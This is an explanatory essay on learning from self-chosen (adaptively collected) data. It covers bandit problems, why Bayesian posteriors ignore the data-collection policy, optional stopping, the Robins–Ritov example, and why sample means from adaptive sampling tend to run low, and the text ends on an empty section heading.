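# Learning from data you chose yourself: feedback between a Bayesian learner's decisions and its evidence

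## What does it mean for a learner to choose its own data?

A learner chooses its own data when its past observations influence which ones it makes next. For example, someone who eats one bad meal at a new restaurant usually stays away, and so doesn't learn whether the kitchen just had an off night. If the first meal is unusually good, the diner comes back, has a few ordinary meals and lowers their opinion of the place. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter on this pattern in human judgment, attributes it to an asymmetry in error correction. People who underestimate an option are less likely to discover the mistake than people who overestimate it, so impressions tend to be too low on average.

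Much software chooses the data it learns from. A recommendation system, for example, shows users some items, logs what they click, and uses the clicks to decide what to show next. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) contrasts such systems with ordinary machine learning, which learns passively from historical data. The feedback also matters to anyone who later analyzes the logs. *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (Wang, Chen and Lu, 2026) points out that the exposure each creator gets on a content platform depends on how earlier users responded, which calls into question the textbook guarantees for averages and margins of error.

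Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, remarked that statistical theory had until recently dealt only with experiments whose samples the experimenter fixes beforehand. He described a new theory in which the size and make-up of the samples are "functions of the observations themselves". In his example, a player chooses between two coins of unknown bias at each toss and wins a dollar for every head. A player who picks a coin at random and keeps it can lose as much as 50 cents a toss, on average, compared with someone who knows the better coin. A player who keeps the coin after heads and switches after tails loses at most about 17 cents a toss in a long game. So there are good reasons to let the data guide the experiment, but it is hard to work out how doing so affects the resulting beliefs.

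### Beliefs, records and policies

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of whatever it does not know (call this unknown $\theta$). Each value of $\theta$ has a likelihood: the probability of the observations if that value were the true one. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1:

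$$\text{posterior}(\theta) \propto \text{prior}(\theta) \times P(\text{observations} \mid \theta)$$

The posterior is the learner's belief after seeing the data, and it serves as the prior for the next data. When an option pays either 0 or 1, the learner can compute the posterior by counting successes and trials. If it starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, and then sees $s$ successes in $n$ trials, its posterior has mean $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The posterior gets narrower as $n$ grows.

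The record is the sequence of the learner's actions and their results so far. Many papers call it the history. A policy is the rule that maps the record to the next action. The rule may involve chance, so *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over actions, conditional on the record. A timetable fixed in advance is also a policy, but it does not depend on the results. Data are self-chosen when the policy responds to earlier results. The literature usually calls such data "adaptively collected".

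Most of the theory concerns the bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A learner repeatedly chooses among several options, often called arms. Each arm gives a random reward from its own fixed distribution, which the learner does not know. After each choice, the learner sees only the reward from the arm it chose.

That last condition creates the feedback loop. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) illustrates this with three examples. An investor who buys one stock each morning can still look up how all the others did, so the purchase has no effect on the evidence. A shop that posts a price learns about some of the other prices it could have posted. A sale at 10 dollars shows that the customer would also have paid 8, but not whether they would have paid 12. A news site that shows a reader one headline learns nothing about how that reader would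 have responded to the rest. The learner's beliefs therefore shape its evidence more when its choices reveal less about the alternatives.

The simplest policy that responds to results is the greedy, or myopic, policy. It takes the action that looks best now and ignores what the learner could find out by trying each action. Russo and colleagues illustrate it with three options that each give a reward of 0 or 1. The learner has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with 2 successes. Its posterior for the 600-success option is concentrated around 0.6. Its posterior for the third option has a mean a little above 0.4 but is spread widely, leaving about an 18% chance that this option is the best of the three. A greedy learner ignores that chance and picks the 600-success option. It will probably keep picking it, because one more result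 hardly changes a belief based on a thousand trials.

### Two kinds of independence

Introductory statistics usually assumes that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every observation comes from the same distribution and none carries information about the others once that distribution is known. Self-chosen data violate this assumption only in some respects, so it helps to consider the results separately from the choices.

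When the learner picks option 1, the payoff is a new draw from that option's distribution, which earlier choices and results don't change. So each result is still independent of all earlier results, given the true success rates and the action.

The actions are not independent in this way, because the policy makes each one depend on earlier results. The number of observations on each option therefore also depends on the results, and the data set as a whole is not an i.i.d. sample. Du, Nair and Janson (2025) add in *Bernstein-von Mises for Adaptively Collected Data* that the data need not even be stationary, so their statistical behaviour can change during the run.

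In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) use a table to show how a learner's choices affect which independent draws it sees. The table has one column for each option and one row for each successive try of that option. Before the run begins, someone fills every cell with an independent draw from its column's distribution. The learner then uncovers cells one at a time, always taking the next one down in the column it has chosen. This procedure is statistically indistinguishable from making each draw on the spot. All the cells are independent, but the contents of those already uncovered determine which cell comes next, so the uncovered part of the table is not a neutral sample of the whole.

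The condition "given the true parameter" matters because, for a learner that does not know the success rate, even ordinary coin tosses are not independent. A run of heads makes another head more probable. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024) notes that if observations were unconditionally independent, past ones would not help predict new ones. Bayesians therefore usually start from a weaker assumption called exchangeability, under which the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability.

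Bayes' rule itself never required i.i.d. data. It requires the correct probability of the record under each hypothesis, and the i.i.d. assumption is just a convenient case in which this probability is easy to write down. For self-chosen data one can build the probability up step by step, as Bibaut and Kallus (2024), in *Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments*, do. In a bandit problem with actions $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and results $r_1, r_2, \dots$ it comes to

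$$P(\text{record} \mid \theta) = \prod_t \pi(a_t \mid \text{record before } t)\; p(r_t \mid a_t, \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the policy picks action $a_t$, and $p$ is the probability that this action yields result $r_t$. Only $\pi$ depends on earlier actions and results, since $p$ depends only on the current action and on $\theta$. (In richer problems, such as a robot moving between rooms, $p$ also depends on the state that earlier actions led to, but the same step-by-step construction works.) Since $\theta$ does not appear in $\pi$, the policy normally drops out of the posterior.

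### A run of three trials

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, use an example small enough to write out in full. Two options each pay 0 or 1, with unknown success rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. The learner tries option 1 once and option 2 once. The third trial goes to whichever did better, and a tie goes to option 1. This is a greedy policy in about its smallest form, and it can produce eight records:

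| Option 1, first try | Option 2, first try | Third trial goes to | Third result | Probability of the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | option 1 (tie) | 0 | $(1-\theta_1)^2(1-\theta_2)$ |
| 0 | 0 | option 1 (tie) | 1 | $\theta_1(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)$ |
| 0 | 1 | option 2 | 0 | $(1-\theta_1)\theta_2(1-\theta_2)$ |
| 0 | 1 | option 2 | 1 | $(1-\theta_1)\theta_2^2$ |
| 1 | 0 | option 1 | 0 | $\theta_1(1-\theta_1)(1-\theta_2)$ |
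| 1 | 0 | option 1 | 1 | $\theta_1^2(1-\theta_2)$ |
| 1 | 1 | option 1 (tie) | 0 | $\theta_1(1-\theta_1)\theta_2$ |
| 1 | 1 | option 1 (tie) | 1 | $\theta_1^2\theta_2$ |

The rule leaves nothing to chance, so $\pi$ equals 1 at every step and the last column contains only the probabilities of the results.

Both kinds of independence are easy to check here. If option 1 pays on its first try, it always gets a second try. If it fails, it gets a second try only when option 2 also fails, which has probability $1-\theta_2$. The amount of data on option 1 therefore depends on option 1's own first result. But whichever option gets the third trial still pays at its own true rate, however it was chosen. Suppose $\theta_1$ is 0.9 and $\theta_2$ is 0.2. The third result is then a success with probability 0.2 if the first two results were 0 and 1, and with probability 0.9 otherwise. Someone who saw only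 the payoffs, and not the actions, would see a success rate that depended on the earlier payoffs.

Four of the table's pre-filled cells matter, two for each option, and the learner uncovers three of them. The hidden cell is always the second try of the option the learner did not choose on the third trial.

The length of the run does not depend on the data in this example. In practice it often does, as when an experimenter stops as soon as the results look good. Shin and colleagues treat this as a separate form of adaptivity. They also distinguish the choice of which option to report afterwards, as when an analyst quotes the average only for the winner. In both cases the results affect what ends up in the analysis, and either can occur even when the trials follow a fixed timetable.

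### Three meanings of "a different posterior"

It is ambiguous to say, as people often do, that self-chosen data lead to a different posterior than an independent sample would. The three-trial example can show how, if we compare it with a fixed timetable that tries option 1, then option 2, then option 1 again, whatever the results.

One reading concerns a single record. Suppose that option 1 paid, option 2 did not, and option 1 paid again. The greedy policy and the fixed timetable can both produce six of the eight records in the table, including this one. Two Bayesians with the same prior see this record. One knows that the third trial was a response to the first two results, and the other knows that it was fixed in advance by the timetable. Should they end up with different posteriors if they differ only in what they know about the reason for the third trial?

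Another reading concerns repeated runs of the three trials, with the true success rates held fixed and a posterior computed after each run. The posteriors vary because payoffs are random. Real deployments vary in the same way. Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) note in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* that running a bandit algorithm twice on the same population typically yields different sequences of rewards. This reading compares the whole spread of posteriors under the greedy policy with the spread under the timetable.

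Bias and coverage belong to this second reading. The bias of an estimate is its average over repeated runs minus the true value, so it describes a procedure, and an analyst cannot determine it from a single record. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value over repeated runs; a 95% interval should contain it in 95% of them. Du and colleagues distinguish two versions. Frequentist coverage holds the true value fixed across runs, and a valid method must reach the stated level whatever that value is. Bayesian coverage draws a new true value from the prior for each run and averages over the draws, so coverage above the stated level at some values can offset coverage below it at others.

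Whether these averages matter depends on what the data are for. Nie and colleagues give the example of a drug company that runs an adaptive trial to find its best treatment. The company may be satisfied once it finds that treatment, but an outside scientist who later uses the data may want an accurate effect size for every treatment, including those the company gave up on early.

The remaining reading concerns where that one learner's posterior settles in the long run, if the trials continue forever past the third under the same greedy rule. It might converge to the true success rates of both options, or of only one. For the diner, the question is whether a lifetime of eating out leads to the right opinion of every restaurant in town.

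These three questions have different answers, and an argument that settles one can leave the other two open. A Bayesian who says the choice of data makes no difference and a frequentist who says it spoils the estimates may both be right, because the Bayesian is usually thinking of one record and the frequentist of repeated runs.

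## Must a Bayesian correct for having chosen the data?

A Bayesian usually doesn't need to correct for having chosen the data, as long as the record is complete. The two Bayesians who saw the same three trials, and differed only in what they knew about the reason for the third, should end up with the same posterior, because the policy for choosing data enters Bayes' rule only as a constant and cancels. This cancellation holds only under certain conditions, and much of the long dispute over whether Bayesians may ignore how their data came about is about those conditions and the prior.

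### Why the policy cancels

The probability of a record is a product of action factors $\pi$ and result factors $p$. Suppose that each action factor has the same value whatever $\theta$ is, and write $C$ for the product of the action factors. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\text{posterior}(\theta) = \frac{C \cdot \text{prior}(\theta) \prod_t p(r_t \mid a_t, \theta)}{\int C \cdot \text{prior}(\theta') \prod_t p(r_t \mid a_t, \theta')\, d\theta'}$$

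and $C$ cancels. What remains is the posterior that a fixed design would give for the same actions and results. Du and colleagues use this step in their proofs, and conclude that Bayesian updating needs no adjustment for adaptivity.

In the record where option 1 pays, option 2 fails and option 1 pays again, the result factors multiply to $\theta_1^2(1-\theta_2)$. With uniform priors the total is $1/3 \times 1/2 = 1/6$, so the posterior density is $6\theta_1^2(1-\theta_2)$, with means of 3/4 for option 1 and 1/3 for option 2. The greedy policy and the timetable both give this answer, since each was certain to pick option 1 for the third trial. If the policy had instead picked the leading option for that trial with probability 0.9, the likelihood would be $0.9\,\theta_1^2(1-\theta_2)$ and the total would be 0.15. The posterior density would still be $6\theta_1^2(1-\theta_2)$, because the factor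 of 0.9 cancels when the likelihood is divided by the total.

A learner that chooses option 1 should not treat that choice as further evidence that option 1 is good. It has already used the results that led to the choice, so it would be counting them twice. Someone who saw only the choice, and not the results, should count it in option 1's favour.

### Stopping rules and the likelihood principle

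Deciding when to stop is also an action, so the same algebra covers it. Suppose one experimenter plans to toss a coin 12 times and another plans to toss until the third head. Both happen to get 3 heads in 12 tosses. If $\theta$ is the probability of heads, this outcome has probability $220\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$ under the first plan and $55\,\theta^3(1-\theta)^9$ under the second, because the second plan requires the last toss to be a head. The constants cancel when the posterior is normalized, so a uniform prior gives a posterior mean of 4/14, or 0.29, in both cases. A significance test gives different results for the two plans. If the coin is fair, the chance of getting 3 or fewer heads in 12 tosses is 7.3%, while the chance of needing 12 or more tosses to get the third head is 3.3%, so only the second experimenter can report significance at the 5% level.

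Bayesians generally accept the algebra here. The likelihood principle holds that two data sets with proportional likelihoods support the same conclusions about $\theta$. Edwards, Lindman and Savage applied this to stopping in a 1963 article for psychologists, writing that the import of the data is "exactly the same as it would be had you planned" that number of observations from the start. Mayo (2013), in *Who is allowed to cheat?*, quotes them and traces a related argument to the statistician George Barnard. In 1952 Barnard argued that a stopping plan is only the experimenter's private intention and should not affect what the data mean. He had changed his mind by 1959, when Savage repeated the argument to him at a meeting.

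Mayo is a philosopher of statistics who judges a test by its error probabilities, meaning how often it would mislead over repeated use. Her main example is an experimenter who keeps sampling until the sample mean lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true mean is zero, a fixed sample size produces such a result 5% of the time, but this stopping rule is certain to produce one eventually. Peter Armitage put the complaint to Savage at the same 1959 meeting: "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that." Mayo argues that repeated trying makes the procedure worse at catching a false claim, whatever the experimenter privately intended, and that an analysis that ignores the stopping rule cannot account for this.

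Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, makes a related complaint about proposals to fix psychology's replication crisis with Bayesian methods. If part of the problem is that scientists ignore the effects of flexible stopping, he finds it odd to recommend a method that ignores them by design.

### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1996) showed in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* that an experimenter cannot be sure of leading a Bayesian to a chosen conclusion if the Bayesian has an ordinary prior, whose probabilities add up properly over infinitely many cases. The learner expects its future posterior to equal, on average, its present belief. If it gives a hypothesis 50%, it cannot be sure of reaching 90%, because then the average would be at least 90%. By the same reasoning, the chance of ever reaching 90% is at most 50/90, or about 56%, under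 any stopping rule.

That cap relies on the learner's own probabilities, which a critic need not share. Frequentists can accept a second guarantee, which holds when the null hypothesis is a single, fully specified distribution. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2020), in *Safe Testing*, show that its average is 1 when such a null is true, so it exceeds $1/\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. De Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, explain that this bound still holds under optional stopping. If the null is true, an experimenter who keeps collecting data until the Bayes factor reaches 20 will get there at most one time in 20, however long they continue.

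One can apply this to Mayo's persistent experimenter. De Heide and Grünwald give the posterior odds for a simple test in which observations have standard deviation 1, the null puts the mean at 0, the alternative draws the mean from a standard normal distribution, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable:

$$\text{odds for an effect} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}} \exp\!\left(\frac{n^2 \bar{x}^2}{2(n+1)}\right)$$

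If the sample mean is exactly 1.96 standard errors from zero, the odds for an effect are 1.7 to 1 after 10 observations. They fall to about 0.5 to 1 after 169, which favors the null, and to 0.07 to 1 after 10,000. An experimenter who reaches 1.96 only after a very long run has therefore mostly collected evidence for the null.

Intervals are more awkward for the Bayesian. Berger and Wolpert, who defended the likelihood principle in a 1988 book, considered someone who samples until a 95% interval excludes zero, using a flat prior, which spreads evenly over the whole number line and so does not add up to 1. Mayo reports that they conceded that this experimenter honestly gets the Bayesian to perceive a nonzero mean, but replied that the Bayesian is misled only from a frequentist viewpoint.

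I think most Bayesians would agree that a better reply starts with the prior. Even a proper smooth prior lets the interval eventually exclude zero when the mean is exactly zero, because it gives that exact value no probability. Anyone who thinks the mean could be exactly zero should give that value a positive probability, and then the bound above applies.

This makes the conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Andrew Gelman, commenting on Mayo's post, accepts that stopping rules don't affect inference within a model, but adds that they still matter for checking the model and for how sensitive the conclusions are to its assumptions.

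### When the policy stays in

Donald Rubin's work on missing data gave the cancellation its usual name, ignorability. The payoffs of the options a learner did not choose are missing data, and the learner's policy is the mechanism that made them missing. *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) explains that the mechanism must depend only on observed data and that, if it has unknown parameters, the prior must treat them as independent of the parameters of the results. Otherwise the pattern of missing data still carries information about the results' parameters. When ignorability holds, the analyst does not need to know the policy.

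The same idea appears in research on medical treatment over time. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, describe trials in which the probability of a patient's second treatment depends on the first treatment and on how the patient responded. To find what would happen under a fixed course of treatment, Robins takes the probability of the full record and deletes the treatment factors. Outside a trial, the epidemiologist has to assume that the records contain everything relevant that the doctors acted on.

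One way for the cancellation to fail is for part of the record to go missing. Suppose that only the third trial survives from the three-trial experiment, and that it shows option 1 paying. Under the timetable, uniform priors give posterior means of 0.67 for option 1 and 0.50 for option 2. Under the greedy policy, option 1 gets the third trial unless it failed and option 2 paid. The likelihood of the surviving entry is therefore

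$$\theta_1\,[\,1-(1-\theta_1)\theta_2\,]$$

and the means are 0.70 and 0.47. The choice of option 1 now carries information about the lost results, even about those of option 2. An analyst with a truncated log therefore needs to know the policy that produced it.

The cancellation also fails if whoever chose the actions knew something relevant that the record leaves out. Suppose the complete record is the same as before, but the third trial was chosen by an insider who knows which option is better and always picks it. The action factor is then 1 when $\theta_1 > \theta_2$ and 0 otherwise, so it depends on $\theta$ and has to stay in the calculation. The posterior means move from 0.75 and 0.33 to 0.78 and 0.30. A less extreme example is a doctor who responds to symptoms without recording them.

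### Priors that depend on the design

Even with a complete record and an honest policy, the design can affect the posterior through the prior. Many Bayesians use default priors, which follow a standard recipe and do not describe anyone's beliefs. A common one, Jeffreys' prior, depends on how much information the experiment is expected to yield. For a coin tossed a fixed number of times, it is proportional to $\theta^{-1/2}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$. For a coin tossed until the third head, it is proportional to $\theta^{-1}(1-\theta)^{-1/2}$, and its integral is infinite. With 3 heads in 12 tosses, the posterior means are 0.27 for the first design and 0.24 for the second, although the likelihoods are proportional.

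De Heide and Grünwald discuss a similar case in regression, where a popular default prior depends on the doses of fertilizer the researcher has applied. Suppose a researcher starts with 20 pots, plans for 40, and checks the results after 23. The prior for 23 pots differs from the prior for 40, and the method doesn't specify which one the researcher should use to decide whether to stop.

Their simulations mainly concern a milder case, in which the prior does not depend on the design but no one quite believes it. The first repeats an experiment by the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, which draws 20,000 data sets from the null and 20,000 from the alternative, with a new effect size from the prior each time, and computes the posterior odds for each data set. Among data sets with odds of about 3.5 to 1, there should be about 3.5 times as many from the favoured hypothesis as from the other. This held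 for samples of 10, and also when sampling continued until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or the sample reached 25. Rouder concluded that optional stopping is no problem for Bayesians.

De Heide and Grünwald then simulated tests of a new fertilizer on wheat that grows to 1 metre on average with the old one. They used a standard default prior for the effect, the Cauchy distribution, but generated the data for the alternative from a fixed mean of 1.3 metres. The stated odds were somewhat off with 10 observations and much further off with optional stopping, where the odds in runs that stopped early tended to overstate the evidence. Other fixed means gave similar results.

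De Heide and Grünwald argue that a Bayesian should care about a fixed effect, even though the posterior is only guaranteed to be right on average over the prior, because hardly anyone believes these priors. A standard Cauchy prior, with the effect measured in metres, gives a new fertilizer more than a 1-in-20 chance of adding at least 6 metres to the average height of corn. They also asked several Bayesians who use Jeffreys' prior for coins to consider a bet that pays 11 cents if the chance of heads is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and costs a dollar if it is within 0.01 of one half. Under that prior, this is a good bet, but most of them declined it.

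These simulations don't contradict the cancellation, because with the same prior, a given record still yields the same odds under either stopping rule. They show that a poorly chosen prior can do more damage when stopping depends on the data. The damage also depends on what one wants from the test. De Heide and Grünwald cite simulations by Schönbrodt and colleagues in which a Bayesian test with optional stopping had good frequentist error rates and needed fewer observations than the standard test.

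### The Robins–Ritov example

The most serious challenge to ignoring the policy comes from an example that Robins and Ritov published in 1997. The record is complete, the chooser used no information hidden from the analyst, and the analyst knows the exact selection probabilities. *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner* (2012) gives a short version. Each of $n$ people has a long list of characteristics $x$, perhaps 100,000 of them for a sample of 1,000 people, and a yes-or-no outcome $Y$ that is expensive to measure. The researcher designs a function $\pi(x)$ that never falls below some positive number $\delta$, and measures each person's $Y$ with that probability. The unknown probability that $Y=1$ for someone with characteristics $x$ is $\theta(x)$, and the goal is to estimate $\psi$, the average of $\theta(x)$ over the population.

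The selection probabilities are known constants, so they cancel, and the likelihood contains only a factor of $\theta(x)$ or $1-\theta(x)$ for each person with a measured outcome. So if a Bayesian's prior for $\theta$ does not depend on $\pi$, neither does the posterior.

The usual frequentist estimate does use $\pi$. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator weights each measured outcome by the inverse of its chance of measurement:

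$$\hat\psi = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{R_i Y_i}{\pi(x_i)}$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if the researcher measured person $i$ and 0 otherwise. Someone with a 1-in-10 chance of measurement stands in for ten people, so the estimate is right on average whatever $\theta$ looks like. Robins and Wasserman also give an interval, $\hat\psi \pm \sqrt{\log(2/\alpha)/(2n\delta^2)}$, that contains the truth with probability at least $1-\alpha$ at any sample size. It is cautious: with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, it extends 0.43 either side for 1,000 people and 0.043 for 100,000.

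Without the weights, an average can be far from the true value. Suppose half of 1,000 people each have a 0.9 chance of being measured and a 0.9 chance that $Y=1$, while both chances are 0.1 for the other half. The true average is 0.5. In a typical sample, the researcher measures 450 people from the first half, with 405 positive outcomes, and 50 from the second half, with 5. The plain average of the measured outcomes is 410/500, or 0.82. The Horvitz–Thompson estimate is (405/0.9 + 5/0.1)/1,000, or 0.5.

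In a version of this problem, Ritov works out the estimate of an honest Bayesian who believes that the success rates are unrelated to the selection probabilities, which a stranger set to save money on another survey. The estimate is close to the plain average of the measured outcomes. Its bias is the covariance between selection probability and success rate, divided by the average selection probability, which is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 in the example above. If success rates and selection probabilities really are unrelated, the plain average is slightly more precise than Horvitz–Thompson. But in a big sample, even a weak correlation can produce a bias larger than the sampling error.

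Robins and Ritov proved in general that no estimator ignoring $\pi$ can be uniformly consistent. However large the sample, some combination of $\theta$ and $\pi$ makes the estimator likely to be far off. *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (Aronow, Robins and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by simulating a treatment with no effect. Its hardest case divides the range of a single characteristic into 100 times as many bins as there are people, and gives alternate bins probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 for both treatment and outcome. People rarely share a bin, so the data contain little information about the pattern within one. Methods that used the true assignment probabilities had clearly smaller errors at every sample size.

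The cancellation still holds, and the posterior is still the right one for someone who holds that prior, but the prior assumes a great deal. Suppose there are 100,000 types of people, half with each selection probability, and the prior draws each type's success rate independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The selection bias is then an average over so many independent draws that its standard deviation is only about 0.0007. The prior therefore all but rules out any selection bias worth mentioning, even though it looks like ignorance. A bias of 0.32 would be more than 400 standard deviations away. *Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior* (2021) calls this "prior dogmatism" and finds that in high-dimensional problems the data have no reasonable chance of overcoming it. In the example, the Bayesian can see that only 5 of the 50 people with low selection probabilities had positive outcomes,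 but has to treat this as a coincidence.

### Can Bayesians repair it?

The economist Christopher Sims wrote a reply to a simpler version of the example. According to Robins and Wasserman, he pointed out that the Bayesian learns so little because the prior doesn't assume that $\theta$ is smooth, so one person's outcome gives no information about similar people. They agree, but answer that with 100,000 characteristics, $\theta$ would have to be extremely smooth before anyone had a useful number of neighbours, and that assuming this much smoothness introduces a large bias.

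Li (2010) proposed a hierarchical prior, under which the success rates come from a common distribution that the learner also estimates. *Bayes factors with (overly) informative priors* (2019) recommends the same remedy because the original prior rules out learning about one rate from another. The hierarchical prior allows the posterior to move, but it does not remove the bias, because a common distribution that does not depend on $\pi$ brings the estimate back to the plain average, which is 0.82 in the example.

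Other replies put $\pi$ back into the analysis. Sims showed that a Bayesian can set aside the original data and model the weighted outcomes $R_iY_i/\pi(x_i)$, which gives a posterior that mimics Horvitz–Thompson. Harmeling and Toussaint (2007) extended the model of how the data arise and derived estimators very similar to Horvitz–Thompson. Ritov discusses a version that is easier to follow, which groups people by selection probability and gives each group its own unknown average. In the example, the groups average 0.9 and 0.1, and weighting them by their shares of the population gives 0.5.

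So some Bayesian procedures do work. The remaining objection is that they are Bayesian in name only. Robins and Wasserman call them "frequentist pursuit" and ask why anyone should bother with them when the frequentist estimator is already available. Ritov argues that someone who believes the selection probabilities are unrelated, or only weakly related, to the outcomes cannot honestly adopt a prior that lets the group averages differ without limit.

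*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post by a Bayesian statistician, argues instead that a truly committed subjective Bayesian can solve the problem by looking at it in the right way. The 2021 analysis of ignorability gives a reason to think so. Once Bayesians see how little probability their prior gives to selection bias, they can reject it as a poor description of what they believe, and adding the selection probability to the model is a natural correction. *Semiparametric Bayesian causal inference* (2018) finds that a prior that depends on the selection probability also gives efficient estimates under strictly weaker conditions. Still, *On robust Bayesian causal inference* (2025) notes that some Bayesians consider such probabilities an unnatural way to describe how data arise.

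How convincing the repair is probably depends on where the selection probabilities came from. If a recommendation system shows people the items it expects them to like, anyone should expect a relation between $\pi$ and $\theta$, and a prior that allows for one is more honest. Ritov's objection has more force in his own case, where a stranger set the probabilities to cut the costs of another survey. There the weights protect against a correlation that the analyst does not expect. In both cases the analyst needs the probabilities. Aronow and colleagues observe that systems which assign treatments by algorithm generally fail to record them, and recommend keeping them.

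## Why do estimates from self-chosen data tend to run low?

Estimates from self-chosen data tend to run low because a lucky start leads to more tries, which correct the estimate, while an unlucky start leads to fewer and often goes uncorrected. The diner's opinions of restaurants run low for the same reason. This pattern appears across repeated runs, so it doesn't conflict with the fact that the policy cancels out of Bayes' rule for any single record.

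The three-trial greedy run is enough to produce the pattern. If both options pay half the time, all eight records are equally likely. Option 1's average is 0 in three of the records, 0.5 in three and 1 in two. The mean of these averages is 0.4375, which is 0.0625 below the true rate. The individual results are unbiased, since option 1 has 7 successes in 14 tries across the eight records. The mean is low because two of the eight runs leave option 1 with a single failed try, and each of these short runs counts as much in the mean as a longer one.

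Shin and colleagues give an identity that makes this precise. If $\hat\mu$ is an option's sample average, $\mu$ its true mean and $N$ the number of times the learner tried it, then

$$E[\hat\mu] - \mu = -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\mu, N)}{E[N]}$$

The bias is negative whenever the average is positively correlated with the number of tries. In the example, the covariance is 0.109 and the expected number of tries is 1.75, so the bias is again −0.0625.

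### The negative-bias theorem

For the same three trials, Nie and colleagues work out the bias at any pair of success rates:

$$\text{bias}_1 = -\tfrac12\,\theta_1(1-\theta_1)\,\theta_2 \qquad \text{bias}_2 = -\tfrac12\,\theta_2(1-\theta_2)(1-\theta_1)$$

Both biases are −0.0625 when both rates are 0.5. When both rates are 0.9, the bias is −0.0405 for option 1 but only −0.0045 for option 2. Option 1's first result affects whether it gets another try only if option 2 paid, which is likely at a rate of 0.9. Option 2's first result matters only if option 1 failed, which is rare. So an option's bias is large when a single result can easily change how often the learner tries it. The better option does not always have the more accurate estimate.

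Their general theorem covers any number of options and rounds, and it places two conditions on the policy. The first, which they call Exploit, is that if the policy would pick an option when its average is low, it would also pick it when its average is higher and everything else is the same. The second, independence of irrelevant options, is that when the policy does not pick an option, that option's results do not affect which of the others it picks. A doctor who gives up on drug A and chooses between B and C according to how badly A went violates this second condition. If both conditions hold, the expected sample average of every option, after any fixed number of rounds, is at or below its true mean. With only two options, Exploit alone is enough to guarantee this. The expected sample average can equal the true mean only if the number of times the option is tried does not depend on its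 own results.

Many standard policies meet both conditions, including the greedy policy and ε-greedy, a variant that picks at random in a small share of rounds. So do upper confidence bound (UCB) policies, which add a bonus for uncertainty to each option's average and pick the option with the highest total. Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true, meets them in common cases such as normal payoffs with normal priors.

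The theorem is about averages over runs, so it doesn't imply that every estimate in a given run is low. Nie and colleagues simulated 10,000 runs of 100 rounds with five options whose payoffs were normally distributed. At least three of the five estimates were too low in 66% of runs under the greedy policy and 74% under a UCB policy. If each estimate were equally likely to be high or low, independently of the others, the figure would be 50%.

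The bias disappears if the learner draws twice from the chosen option each time, using one draw to guide later choices and keeping the other for the estimate. The reserved draws are a fair sample, but the estimate then uses only half the data. In a simulation of a greedy policy with five options and 40 rounds, this method's mean squared error was 7% higher than that of the ordinary biased averages. Nie and colleagues also propose adding known random noise to the policy's choices, then estimating the unknown means from the results, conditional on those choices. In the same simulation, this left about 16% of the original bias and roughly halved the mean squared error. However, the analyst must know the policy and must arrange for the noise before data collection begins.

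### Diluting a good start

The bias appears even when the learner keeps sampling an option but samples it less after a bad start, as when a firm hires fewer graduates from a university that has disappointed it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, analyzes a model with two periods. A learner first observes two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It then observes ten more if their average is positive, but only one more if it is negative. Finally, it averages all the payoffs it has seen.

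The calculation takes a few steps:

- The first two payoffs have an average of +0.564 in the typical good start and −0.564 in the typical bad one (these are the means of the positive and negative halves of the distribution), and each kind of start has probability one half.
- After a good start, the first two payoffs make up 2 of 12 observations. The later payoffs average 0, so the expected final average is 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094.
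- After a bad start, they make up 2 of 3 observations, so the expected final average is −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376.
- The mean of 0.094 and −0.376 is −0.141.

Denrell also reports that 58.7% of the final averages are below zero (an exact calculation gives 58.5%). The learner handles its data correctly. The bias comes entirely from the weight of the first impression, which is four times as large after a bad start as after a good one.

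The size of the bias is proportional to the standard deviation of the payoffs, so a standard deviation of 5 makes it −0.705. Its sign depends on the policy. A learner that takes ten more observations after a bad start and one after a good start, like an inspector who follows up on suspicious results, ends up with an average of +0.141. Denrell proves that, for any payoff distribution, the expected average is too low if a higher first average leads to a larger second sample, and too high if it leads to a smaller one. The same holds for learners who give more weight to recent payoffs. The bias fades as observations of every option accumulate, although *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) points out that averages at data-dependent stopping times can fail to converge to the truth without further conditions.

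### What changes for a Bayesian

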